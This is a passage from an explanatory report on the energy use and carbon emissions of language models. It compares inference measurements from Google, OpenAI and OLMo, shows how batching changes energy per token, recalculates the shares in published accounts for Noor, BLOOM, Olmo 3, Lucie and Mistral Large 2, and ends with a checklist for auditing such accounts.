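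The 30 tonnes is an estimate of what Noor would emit if it had GPT-3's traffic, not of GPT-3's own emissions. The figure of 26 joules is for a model with 13 billion parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. With that traffic, Noor would need about 5,200 A100s running day and night, and within nine hours it would use more electricity than was used to train its largest model.

### Why batching matters so much

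Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on one. Yet Noor's training used only 0.55 joules per token, compared with 26 joules in the inference forecast. At 20 tokens a second, the GPU performs about half a trillion useful operations a second, while the same chip performed 100 trillion a second in training.

The chip spends most of its time reading from memory. To produce one token, it has to read every parameter (26 GB for the largest Noor model), which takes far longer than the arithmetic. In training, the GPU processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters. Batching gives inference some of the same benefit. The server collects requests from several users, reads the parameters once and calculates the next token for all of them. However, individual users may wait longer, and the batches fill up only when enough requests arrive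 at about the same time.

Morrison and colleagues measured this effect for the 2025 OLMo account by sending 2,400 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to a model running on one H100. The prompts arrived all at once in one test and at random intervals in the others, averaging eight or one per second. The prompts averaged roughly 225 to 250 tokens and the responses 190 to 230. The table shows the results, assuming 210 tokens per response, for OLMo 2 13B, which is the same size as the largest Noor model.

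| Arrival of requests | Time per 100 requests | Energy for 2,400 requests | Energy per response | Energy per output token | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 6.6 s | 0.033 kWh | 0.014 Wh | 0.24 J | 22.1 billion responses |
| 8 a second | 13 s | 0.057 kWh | 0.024 Wh | 0.41 J | 12.8 billion responses |
| 1 a second | 101 s | 0.386 kWh | 0.161 Wh | 2.8 J | 1.89 billion responses |

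The same model on the same chip used almost twelve times as much energy per token when requests came in slowly, because it took fifteen times as long to finish the work while still drawing about three quarters as much power.

The energy column probably already includes the data centre's overhead, because its figure for requests sent all at once works out to an average of 750 watts, above an H100's rating of 700. Dividing by the PUE of 1.2 gives a more plausible 625 watts. Morrison and colleagues treat the measurements as a lower bound because they leave out the server's processors and memory, and the power needed to keep the model loaded while it waits for requests.

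Even at one request a second, OLMo 2 13B used about a ninth of the energy per token that Noor forecast. The narrower boundary explains little of the difference, because the A100 alone accounts for 22 of Noor's 26 joules, including overhead. The H100 is faster than the A100, the serving software was newer, and some requests would have overlapped even at one a second. The largest Noor model would break even after 29 billion tokens at 2.8 joules per token, and after about 340 billion at 0.24 joules. Noor's break-even estimate of 3 billion tokens is therefore fair for a lightly used server in 2022 but much too low for a busy one today.

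OLMo 2 13B breaks even after about 400 billion tokens at the slowest rate and 4.6 trillion at the fastest. Both figures are far higher than Noor's, partly because OLMo 2 13B's developers trained it on 5.6 trillion tokens, 37 times as many as Noor was trained on. Morrison and colleagues note that the largest providers generate up to hundreds of billions of tokens a day. At 200 billion a day, OLMo 2 13B would reach the higher break-even point in a little over three weeks.

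Break-even points for other models, in billions of responses, vary widely:

| Model | All at once | 8 a second | 1 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 18.2 | 1.91 | 0.44 |
| OLMoE | 21.7 | 3.51 | 0.86 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 20.9 | 7.68 | 1.05 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 22.1 | 12.8 | 1.89 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13.3 | 7.52 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 276 | 59.5 | 9.12 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the highest numbers because Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than the compute-optimal amount for a model of its size. Developers do this to get a small model that performs well and is cheap to run.

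Using a smaller model saves much less energy when the GPU is not busy. OLMo 1B is a thirteenth of the size of the 13-billion-parameter model. It used an eighth as much energy when all the requests were sent at once, but 43% as much when they were sent at one per second.

The break-even counts have some error. Morrison and colleagues report that training OLMo 2 13B used 230 MWh and emitted 101 tonnes. At the carbon intensity they give for Iowa, where the model was trained, 230 MWh would emit 81 tonnes, or 90 if that figure excludes overhead. The counts for this model could be 12 to 25% too high. The counts also include emissions from only the final training run. Development of the 13-billion-parameter group emitted another 46 tonnes, and including it would raise the highest count from 22 billion responses to 32 billion.

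Idle time can matter more than either correction for someone running an open model privately. Suppose a laboratory keeps OLMo 2 13B ready on its own H100 and receives 1,000 questions a day. Olmo 3's idle GPUs each drew at least 130 watts. At that rate, idling would use about 3.1 kWh a day, or 3.1 Wh per question, which is nearly twenty times the 0.16 Wh used to answer a question in the slowest test.

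### What Google and OpenAI measured

Large providers have enough traffic to keep their machines busy, and two of them have published measurements from real use. Elsworth and colleagues at Google studied Gemini Apps, the company's consumer chatbot, in May 2025. They identified every model behind the service, including the small ones that classify and route prompts, and recorded power at the power supplies of the machines assigned to each. Then they divided the energy by the number of prompts.

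The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh:

| Component | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Main processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

The study leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and the network outside the data centre, but it is still much more complete than a laboratory benchmark. When Elsworth and colleagues recalculated the result more narrowly, counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 Wh. Their full figure is 2.4 times that. Their breakdown also shows that the full total is 1.72 times the energy of the AI chips alone, a ratio that can be used to roughly correct other measurements that count only the chips.

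OpenAI's *Inference Water and Energy Use* (Chun, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026), published on 9 December, reports that the median query used 0.33 Wh. OpenAI sampled 0.1% of the queries to ChatGPT and to Codex, its coding agent, in July 2026, including text, image and audio requests. The researchers traced each query to the servers that processed it and combined hourly GPU energy readings with data-centre records from three cloud companies. The figure covers processors, memory, networking, cooling, electrical losses and idle or unavailable machines.

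OpenAI rents its data centres, so it depends on the owners for much of this information. The three cloud companies provide more than a quarter of its inference capacity. That is a large sample, but the remaining sites may differ in cooling, hardware or workloads.

The two energy figures are close, but OpenAI's median query emits 0.15 grams of CO2e and Google's emits 0.03 grams. Most of this fivefold difference comes from how the companies count electricity.

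| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Median energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.33 Wh |
| Electricity factor | yearly, market-based | regional grid, by the hour for US sites |
| Grams of CO2e per kWh | 94 | about 455 |
| Emissions from electricity | 0.023 g | 0.15 g |
| Emissions from making hardware | 0.010 g | not counted |
| Electricity at the local grid's factor | 0.083 g | 0.15 g |

Google's clean power contracts lower its market-based factor to 94 grams. The grids that supply its data centres averaged 345 grams in the same year. With that grid average, the electricity for the median Gemini prompt emits 0.083 grams, and OpenAI's figure is 1.8 times as high instead of five times. The difference in energy accounts for a factor of about 1.4. The remaining factor of 1.3 is the gap between 345 and 455 grams, which could come from different regions and hours of use or from different sources of grid data.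 The 455 grams is also approximate, because it is one median divided by another.

Neither company's carbon figure is wrong, but comparing 0.03 with 0.15 is a poor way to judge which chatbot is more efficient. Comparing kilowatt-hours is safer, although the OpenAI sample is fourteen months newer and includes pictures, sound and coding, while Google's covers only text.

### Why the median is too low for a total

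Both headline figures are medians. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts, with very long texts or on underused machines, use a disproportionate share of the energy and raise the mean. The median is a reasonable measure of what a typical prompt uses, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would underestimate the total because it doesn't reflect how much energy those few prompts use.

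Google's median also has an unusual definition. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Suppose a small model serves 60% of prompts at an average of 0.24 Wh and a large one serves 40% at 1.2 Wh. The median by this method is 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 0.62 Wh. If the large model used ten times as much energy, the median would stay the same.

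The method can also exaggerate changes over time. In the example, the median would jump fivefold if the small model's share fell just below half. Google reports that the energy of its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. Some of the 23-fold reduction could come from moving ordinary prompts to smaller models. This would save energy on those prompts, but the service's mean energy per prompt may not have fallen 33-fold.

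Chun and colleagues assigned energy to individual queries, so their median is the median across queries. They also report averages and 90th percentiles. A calculation of OpenAI's total should use the averages. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the "average query" at 0.34 Wh in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. Altman didn't say how the figure was calculated or what it included, so its similarity to the 2026 median can't show whether ChatGPT became more or less efficient in between.

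Long reasoning is one reason for the gap between median and mean energy per query. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a study published by Microsoft, models large-scale use and estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with half of its estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. It estimates that long reasoning and agent queries use more than ten times as much energy as ordinary ones. They generate more tokens and take up more of the GPU's memory, so fewer of them fit in a batch. If a tenth of a service's queries were of this kind, they could more than double its electricity use but would barely change the median.

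Coding agents widen the gap further. An agent reads files, runs commands and checks the results, and each step sends the model another request that includes much of the earlier work. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) argues that a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, should use orders of magnitude more energy than a median query. A hundred steps at 0.3 Wh each would already use 30 Wh, and most of those steps would have much longer inputs than a chat message. OpenAI's median includes Codex, but if most queries in the sample are ordinary chats, the median reflects those chats and is a poor basis for estimating the footprint of someone who uses an agent all day.

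### Estimating closed models from outside

Without a provider's measurements, outsiders have to infer the energy from what they know about the model. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* did this for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. It assumed 100 billion active parameters and a response of 500 tokens, which takes:

2 × 100 billion × 500 = 10¹⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimated that a GPT-4o query uses 0.3 Wh, based on assumptions about how efficiently H100s run the model. It considered this figure pessimistic for most queries but warned that long inputs and reasoning models could use substantially more. Later measurements from Google and OpenAI were close to the estimate, but they only partly confirm it because neither company measured GPT-4o separately.

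Other estimates were much higher. Elsworth and colleagues cite a 2023 study by de Vries that put a GPT-3.5 prompt at about 3 Wh, and the EcoLogits calculator, which gives 1.8 to 7 Wh for a response of only 50 tokens. The Microsoft study concludes that widely reported estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they assumed conditions unlike those in a large service. This explanation is plausible, since batching alone changed energy use twelvefold in the OLMo tests. Google and Microsoft both benefit from low figures, but Epoch AI reached a similar result without their data.

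The Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range (CLEER), which Sustainable AI Group released in September 2026, estimates the energy use of closed models from measurements of open ones. According to the group's *CLEER Dashboard*, the researchers ran open models on known hardware and measured their power draw in more than 2,400 tests with over 425 million tokens. They then matched each closed model to the open models with the most similar observed performance, and used the measured power curves to estimate its energy per token. They applied this estimate to typical chat and agent sessions, with allowances for the rest of the server, idle capacity, cooling, manufacturing the hardware, and constructing the building.

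*Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (Heatmap, 2026) reports that CLEER's energy estimates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's larger models, including Opus and Sol, average almost four times those for the companies' smaller models, Haiku and Terra. The comparison assumes the same number of tokens for every model, so it reflects energy per token but not differences in how much each model writes. If the larger model solves a problem in a quarter of the tokens, the two use about the same energy.

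The weakest step is matching closed models to open ones, because a closed model can behave like an open one and still run on different chips, with larger batches or with software that skips some of the work. Even for open models, test results can differ widely. Elsworth and colleagues compare two benchmarks of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, which give about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour, or 1.7 Wh and 0.28 Wh per prompt. An estimate for a model of unknown size and hardware is unlikely to be more certain. CLEER's rankings are probably more reliable than its absolute values, because an error in the assumed batch size or cooling would affect many models in the same direction. Boris Gamazaychikov, the group's chief executive, told Heatmap that he hopes any provider who disagrees will respond with data.

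CLEER's default settings matter as much for carbon as its energy estimate. It assumes a PUE of 1.45 and electricity from on-site gas generators, which emit 640 grams per kilowatt-hour. Those settings would raise emissions from the electricity for Google's median prompt nearly ninefold, from 0.023 to 0.20 grams. Users can change both settings, and should if they know where a provider runs its models.

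### From one query to a year

To get a yearly total, an accountant multiplies the mean energy per query by the number of queries and the carbon intensity. Take an imaginary service that answers a billion queries a day. Nine in ten use 0.33 Wh, and the rest are long reasoning tasks that use fifteen times as much:

mean energy = 0.9 × 0.33 + 0.1 × 4.95 = 0.79 Wh

yearly energy = 0.79 Wh × 1 billion × 365 = 289,000 MWh

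The service emits about 131,000 tonnes a year at 455 grams per kilowatt-hour. Using the median of 0.33 Wh instead would give 55,000 tonnes, less than half the correct result.

The calculation also assumes that the mean stays constant all year. Models and habits change fast, so it is better to calculate each month separately and add the results. Anyone using a published figure should also check that it defines a query the same way the count does. One instruction to a coding agent can trigger dozens of requests to the model, so multiplying the energy per instruction by the number of requests would overstate the total many times over.

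Training emissions can be spread over queries, as Noor's 36.5 tonnes were earlier. Suppose the imaginary service runs one model for a year, and the model's final training run emitted 8,176 tonnes, the amount *Hugging Carbon* estimates for Llama 3.1 405B. Over 365 billion queries, that is 0.022 grams per query, which adds 6% to the average of 0.36 grams emitted by answering one. Total emissions from inference exceed those from the final training run after 23 days.

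The result changes if the account includes everything that led up to that run. In the Olmo 3 account, the final runs caused only 15% of emissions. If the same were true of the imaginary model, building it would have emitted about 54,000 tonnes, or 0.15 grams per query, and inference would take about five months to emit as much. With only ten million queries a day, the final run alone would add 2.2 grams to each query, six times the emissions from answering it.

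Chun and colleagues exclude pretraining from their figure of 0.33 Wh per query and discuss separately how to spread its energy over queries. This is sensible because the energy used to answer a query is measured, while its share of pretraining energy depends on which models and time period are chosen. But a figure for pretraining alone leaves out post-training, experiments and unreleased models.

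A company that releases several models a year could instead divide all the electricity it used for research and training in a year by the number of queries it answered that year. This method needs no forecast of how long a model will last, and it includes work that failed. The disadvantage is that it assigns today's users the emissions from developing models that only next year's users will have, so in a year of rapid expansion the figure per query would look high even if every existing model had become more efficient.

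## Adding the sources up and comparing their shares

Each source's share of a project's carbon footprint depends on how much work the team did and where they did it. Both effects are easy to see in Noor's account, because its electricity came from grids whose carbon intensities differ about twentyfold.

### Noor's total

| Source | Location | Electricity | Grams of CO2e per kWh | Emissions | Share of electricity | Share of emissions |
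|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and transfers | Bahrain | 3.5 MWh | 1,188 | 4.2 t | 6% | 12% |
| Text filtering | Netherlands | 2.35 MWh | 410 | 0.96 t | 4% | 3% |
| Experiments | Luxembourg | 10.7 MWh | 60 | 0.65 t | 18% | 2% |
| Training, smallest model | Luxembourg | 2.1 MWh | 60 | 0.13 t | 4% | under 1% |
| Training, three larger models | Emirates | 39.5 MWh | 600 | 23.7 t | 67% | 65% |
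| Laptops and screens | France | 0.33 MWh | 56 | 0.02 t | 1% | under 1% |
| Laptops and screens | Emirates | 0.66 MWh | 600 | 0.40 t | 1% | 1% |
| Flights | – | – | – | 6.4 t | – | 18% |
| Total | | 59.14 MWh | | 36.5 t | | |

In their summary, Lakim and colleagues group text filtering and experiments under research and development, which caused 4% of the emissions. Training all four models used 70% of the electricity and caused 65% of the emissions.

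The estimates for storage and flights are the least certain. With newer estimates of drive power and a world-average grid for transfers, storage and transfers would emit about 1.2 tonnes. Flights would emit about 13.7 tonnes if the scientists flew economy and the account included contrails. With these values, and with smaller mistakes in the other estimates corrected, the total is about 41 tonnes. Training then accounts for 59%, flights for 34% and storage for 3%. The total rises by only 11% because the changes partly cancel out, but flights' share nearly doubles and storage becomes a minor source.

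### Moving Noor to France

Lakim and colleagues estimate that running all of Noor's computations in France would have cut the total to 14.9 tonnes, with flights making up 42%. But those figures match moving only the training done in the Emirates. At 56 grams per kilowatt-hour, that training would emit 2.2 tonnes instead of 23.7. Adding the unchanged emissions from the other sources, with flights at their unrounded 6.32 tonnes, gives exactly 14.9 tonnes.

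If all 59.14 MWh came from the French grid, electricity would account for 3.3 tonnes of emissions and the whole project for 9.7. Most of the further reduction comes from storage, whose emissions would fall from 4.2 tonnes to 0.2. Storage is arguably not computation, but moving everything except storage and laptops to the French grid would give a project total of 14.1 tonnes, which doesn't match the published figure either.

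| Scenario | Total | Training | Storage | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 36.5 t | 65% | 12% | 18% |
| Emirates training moved to France | 14.9 t | 16% | 28% | 42% |
| All electricity from France | 9.7 t | 24% | 2% | 66% |
| All electricity at the world average of 475 g | 34.5 t | 57% | 5% | 19% |

The published scenario therefore understates the benefit of moving, which would cut the total by 73% instead of 59%. It also understates how much flights would then matter. With all the electricity from France, cancelling one of the three rounds of flights would save 2.1 tonnes, almost as much as the 2.3 tonnes from training all four models. At France's 2024 carbon intensity of 21.7 grams, the total would be 7.7 tonnes, 83% of it from flights.

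### Adding hardware and deployment to Noor's account

Noor's training and experiments took 76,900 A100-hours. At the 13 grams per GPU-hour used in the OLMo accounts, making the GPUs and their servers adds 1.0 tonne, which brings the total to 37.5 tonnes. Manufacturing accounts for just under 3% of that total, or 9% if all the electricity came from France.

Deployment can change the shares far more. Generating a billion tokens emits 3.4 tonnes at the forecast 26 joules per token and the world-average carbon intensity of electricity. One A100 running constantly would take about 19 months to generate that many tokens. The table shows the shares at three volumes of use.

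| Source | No use | 1 billion tokens | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 64% | 58% | 33% | 6% |
| Flights | 17% | 16% | 9% | 2% |
| Storage and transfers | 11% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| Experiments and filtering | 4% | 4% | 2% | under 1% |
| Hardware | 3% | 2% | 1% | under 1% |
| Laptops and screens | 1% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Deployment | – | 8% | 48% | 90% |
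| Total | 37.5 t | 40.9 t | 71.6 t | 379 t |

Emissions from deployment overtake those from everything else at about 11 billion tokens. The deployment figure covers only electricity, and counting the manufacture of the GPUs that serve the model would add about 5% to it.

Deployment emissions depend as much on the energy used per token as on the number of tokens. On a busy server that used 0.24 joules per token, as in the fastest OLMo 2 13B test, processing 100 billion tokens would emit only 3.2 tonnes, or 8% of the total. Lightly used servers spend more of their energy waiting. During BLOOM's 18-day test deployment, which handled an average of 558 requests an hour and emitted about 19 kg a day, Luccioni and colleagues found that about three quarters of the electricity went into keeping the model in memory, ready for requests. For a service like that, the number of days online predicts emissions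 better than the number of tokens.

### Shares in the published accounts

The next table gives the published shares for six models, with a second row for BLOOM that covers the whole BigScience workshop. "Final training" and "development" cover only electricity. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Account | Total | Final training | Development | Hardware | Other sources | What the total covers |
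|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | 36.5 t | 65% | 4% | – | storage 12%, flights 18%, laptops 1% | project before release, without hardware |
| BLOOM, final run | 50.5 t | 78% | – | 22% | – | one training run, including idle power |
| BLOOM, whole workshop | 139.6 t | 28% | 47% | 26% | – | all the workshop's computing on Jean Zay |
| OLMo (2025) | 493 t | 63% | 32% | 4% | – | computing before release, without other server parts |
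| Olmo 3 | 4,251 t | 15% | 65% | 4% | synthetic data 16% | computing before release, including post-training |
| Lucie 7B | 21.1 t | 54% | – | 42% | leaks and diesel 4% | one training campaign and its share of the centre |
| Mistral Large 2 | 20,400 t | 85.5%, including use | – | 11% | at most 3.5% | training and 18 months of use |

The workshop total of 139.6 tonnes for BLOOM corrects the 123.8 tonnes published by Luccioni and colleagues. They estimate that all the workshop's computing emitted 66.3 tonnes through dynamic power and another 73.3 through idle power and manufacturing, which gives the corrected total. The published total equals the 73.3 tonnes plus the 50.5 for the final run alone. Those 50.5 tonnes already include that run's idle power and manufacturing, so the published total counts those emissions twice and leaves out the dynamic power of every other run.

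BLOOM's final training run caused only 37% of the workshop's dynamic emissions. A 104-billion-parameter model caused 23%, one with about a billion parameters 14%, and smaller experiments, evaluation and data processing most of the rest. Morrison and colleagues believed in 2025 that they were the first to estimate development emissions for a large language model, but Luccioni and colleagues had already done so for BLOOM. Olmo 3's high development share therefore differs less from earlier models than it appears from the two OLMo accounts.

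However, not all of BLOOM's 63% was experimentation, because the workshop released some of the smaller models. Counting the billion-parameter model as a final product would lower the development share to 49%. Similarly, Meta's OPT developers estimated that experiments roughly doubled their model's footprint, which means they made up about half of the total.

### Matching the boundaries

Development's share can be calculated from the published data using electricity instead of carbon, which removes the effect of using different grids for different stages. Hardware's share can also be recalculated as if every project had used the same grid. The table does this for the French grid, at 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour, and the Texas grid, at 332 grams, counting only electricity and hardware. For Lucie, hardware includes leaks and diesel, and for Noor it is the 1.0 tonne added above.

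| Account | Development's share of training and development electricity | Hardware's share in France | Hardware's share in Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | 20% | 44% | 5% |
| BLOOM | 63% | 43% | 5% |
| OLMo (2025) | 33% | 42% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 | 81% | 39% | 4% |
| Lucie 7B | not recorded | 46% | 5% |

The published hardware shares range from 4% to 46%, but on a common grid they nearly agree.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five estimates rely on BLOOM's figure for making a server: BLOOM's own, both OLMo accounts, and the figure added to Noor's. Lucie's estimate is more independent, but it includes cooling equipment and storage and assumes longer lifetimes. If only servers and GPUs were counted, hardware would make up 25% of Lucie's emissions from electricity and hardware on the French grid.

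Development's share still differs greatly between projects after the correction for grids. Noor's rises from 4% of all emissions to 20% of the electricity for training and experiments, but that is still a quarter of Olmo 3's share. Some of the gap must be real, since the Olmo 3 team ran far more experiments and had more stages of training to tune.

Other differences can't be corrected. Léobet and colleagues did not separately count the failed runs and tuning before Lucie's final campaign, and they expect their figure to be too low by an unknown factor. Only Noor's account has data on flights. Mistral AI does not publish electricity use, so nobody can recalculate its total for another grid or precisely separate training from use.

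### Mistral Large 2

The total for Mistral Large 2 is nearly five times Olmo 3's, and it is the only main total in the table that includes the model's use. Mistral AI reports that the model's impacts are 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, 281,000 cubic metres of water, and depletion of minerals and metals equivalent to 660 kg of antimony, a scarce element used as the reference. A 400-token response from the company's assistant, Le Chat, emits 1.14 grams of CO2e, uses 45 millilitres of water and depletes minerals and metals equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony.

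The consultancy Carbone 4 carried out the study with support from ADEME, the French ecological transition agency. Willison reproduced the text of the company's breakdown by stage:

| Stage | Greenhouse gases | Water | Minerals and metals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading and storing data, developers' laptops | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Building data centres | under 1% | under 1% | 1.5% |
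| Making, transporting and disposing of servers | 11% | 5% | 61% |
| Running servers for training and inference | 85.5% | 91% | 29% |

Running the servers caused about 17,400 tonnes of emissions, and making them caused about 2,200. The other stages together caused at most about 700. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* calls the hardware impacts significant but hard to measure, because manufacturers provide little data on GPUs.

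The 85.5% combines training and inference, and Mistral AI does not say how much each contributed. The total of 20,400 tonnes is also hard to interpret. The company calls it the footprint of training Large 2, but dates it to January 2025, "after 18 months of usage". It had released Large 2 only six months earlier, in July 2024, so the 18 months probably include development or the use of earlier models.

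Press reports interpreted this in different ways:

- ITPro's *Mistral's new sustainability tracker tool shows the impact AI has* (2025) describes the total as covering both training and 18 months of use, and attributes the 85.5% to both. But when it compares the water use with that of French households, it attributes all of the water to training.
- The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* (2025) also says the total covers both, but credits training alone with the 85.5%.
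- *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions* (2025) attributes the whole 20,400 tonnes to training, while giving the 85.5% as the share for training and inference together.

ITPro's description of the carbon total fits the company's breakdown best, since that breakdown has a single line for training and inference.

Mistral AI's figures allow a rough upper limit on the share of emissions from use. If the totals include every response, and each depletes 0.16 milligrams of minerals and metals, then the 660 kg total is enough for at most 4.1 billion responses of 400 tokens. The same calculation gives higher limits for water (6.2 billion) and carbon (17.9 billion). At 1.14 grams each, 4.1 billion responses would emit 4,700 tonnes, or 23% of the total. Training and other work apart from answering users would then account for at least about three quarters of emissions.

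This limit assumes that the figures for Le Chat apply to all use of the model. Customers using other services may have relied on different hardware or electricity grids, and the study may have divided the servers' manufacturing impacts differently for the total and for a single response. The Decoder's conclusion that training dominated could therefore be right, even though the 85.5% figure does not show it.

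The per-response figure is also hard to compare with other companies' figures. It is about eight times OpenAI's 0.15 grams for a median query, but it includes manufacturing and assumes a fixed response length. Per token, it comes to 2.9 milligrams, a little below the 3.4 milligrams in Noor's forecast at the world average.

Mistral AI said it would update its reports and publish the results in ADEME's public database. No later disclosure appears to have separated training from inference. The company regards inference's share of the total as an internal indicator, so an update might not reveal it either.

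### How companies divided training and use

A company that runs its own machines can measure the split between training and inference across all its models. Google and Meta published such figures around 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Patterson and colleagues reported that inference used about three fifths of Google's machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021, and training, including research, used about two fifths. According to Luccioni and colleagues, inference caused about a third of Meta's machine-learning carbon footprint, and data management, storage and training caused the rest.

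Much of the apparent difference could come from what each company counted. Meta's total includes data storage and management. If these made up 30% of the total, inference would be nearly half of the rest. Meta's figure is also for carbon, while Google's is for energy. Finally, Meta's figure includes large recommendation systems, which run constantly but need fresh data and frequent retraining.

The often-cited estimate that inference makes up 80 to 90% of machine-learning computing comes from a 2019 article about Nvidia's workload, according to Luccioni and colleagues. The estimate is of computing rather than carbon, so it does not contradict Meta's figure of one third.

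None of these figures is a good guide to today's language models, because chatbots have greatly increased inference and development compute has also grown. The newer measurements from Google and OpenAI don't update the split between training and inference, because they give the energy per query but not the company's total for training. Morand and colleagues expect inference to outweigh training over a model's life, but note that estimating inference would require user information held by companies.

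### Checks on a published account

Most of the problems described so far show up with a calculator and the published figures. A reader can run these checks on any account that gives enough detail:

1. Add up the lines. Noor's electricity and emissions both match their printed totals. BLOOM's workshop total does not, and the missing tonnes show which figure went into the sum by mistake.

2. Divide the emissions from electricity by the kilowatt-hours. The result should be close to the carbon intensity of the stated grid. In the 2025 OLMo account, a model called OLMo 7B (Twin) used 114 MWh and emitted 70 tonnes, which implies 614 grams per kilowatt-hour. The paper's own clusters, in Texas and Iowa, have intensities of 332 and about 350 grams. The model may have trained somewhere else, or the figure may be wrong. At the Texas intensity, it would have emitted 38 tonnes.

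3. Find out whether the electricity figure already includes the data centre's overhead. Luccioni and colleagues list 1,287 MWh for GPT-3 and 433 MWh for BLOOM in the same column. Multiplying GPT-3's figure by 429 grams gives 552 tonnes, the total with overhead, so the 1,287 MWh include it. BLOOM's 433 MWh do not. Comparing the two figures directly makes GPT-3's electricity use look three times BLOOM's instead of 2.5 times.

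4. Divide the electricity by the GPU-hours to get the average power per GPU. An exact match with the chip's rated power, as with BLOOM's 400 watts, suggests that nobody measured it. With overhead included, Lucie's H100s averaged about 900 watts and those in Olmo 3's final runs about 1,310. A figure of 300 watts for a busy H100 would suggest that something is missing.

5. Compare the GPU-hours with the operations needed. Lucie has 7 billion parameters and trained on about 2.3 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 9.7 × 10²² operations. Dividing by 574,564 GPU-hours gives 47 teraFLOP/s per GPU, less than a sixth of the 299 that the Olmo 3 model of the same size achieved. At that speed, Lucie would have needed about 90,000 GPU-hours. The account isn't necessarily wrong, since slow code and waiting also use GPU time, but the result suggests that faster training could have cut Lucie's emissions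 far more than a longer hardware life.

6. Divide the manufacturing emissions by the kilowatt-hours. For the five projects compared above, the result is between 14 and 19 grams. Mistral AI's shares imply that manufacturing emitted 13% as much as electricity. If its hardware were like the others, its electricity would have averaged roughly 110 to 150 grams per kilowatt-hour. Yet the company says its computing often took place in regions with carbon-intensive power. At 385 grams, manufacturing would come to about 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, around three times as much as in the other accounts. Either much of the electricity was fairly clean or the study used a much higher estimate for hardware.

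7. Recalculate any comparison with everyday life. Lakim and colleagues put the average American's footprint at about 20 tonnes a year and describe Noor's 36.5 tonnes as slightly more than two years' worth. It is about 1.8 years.
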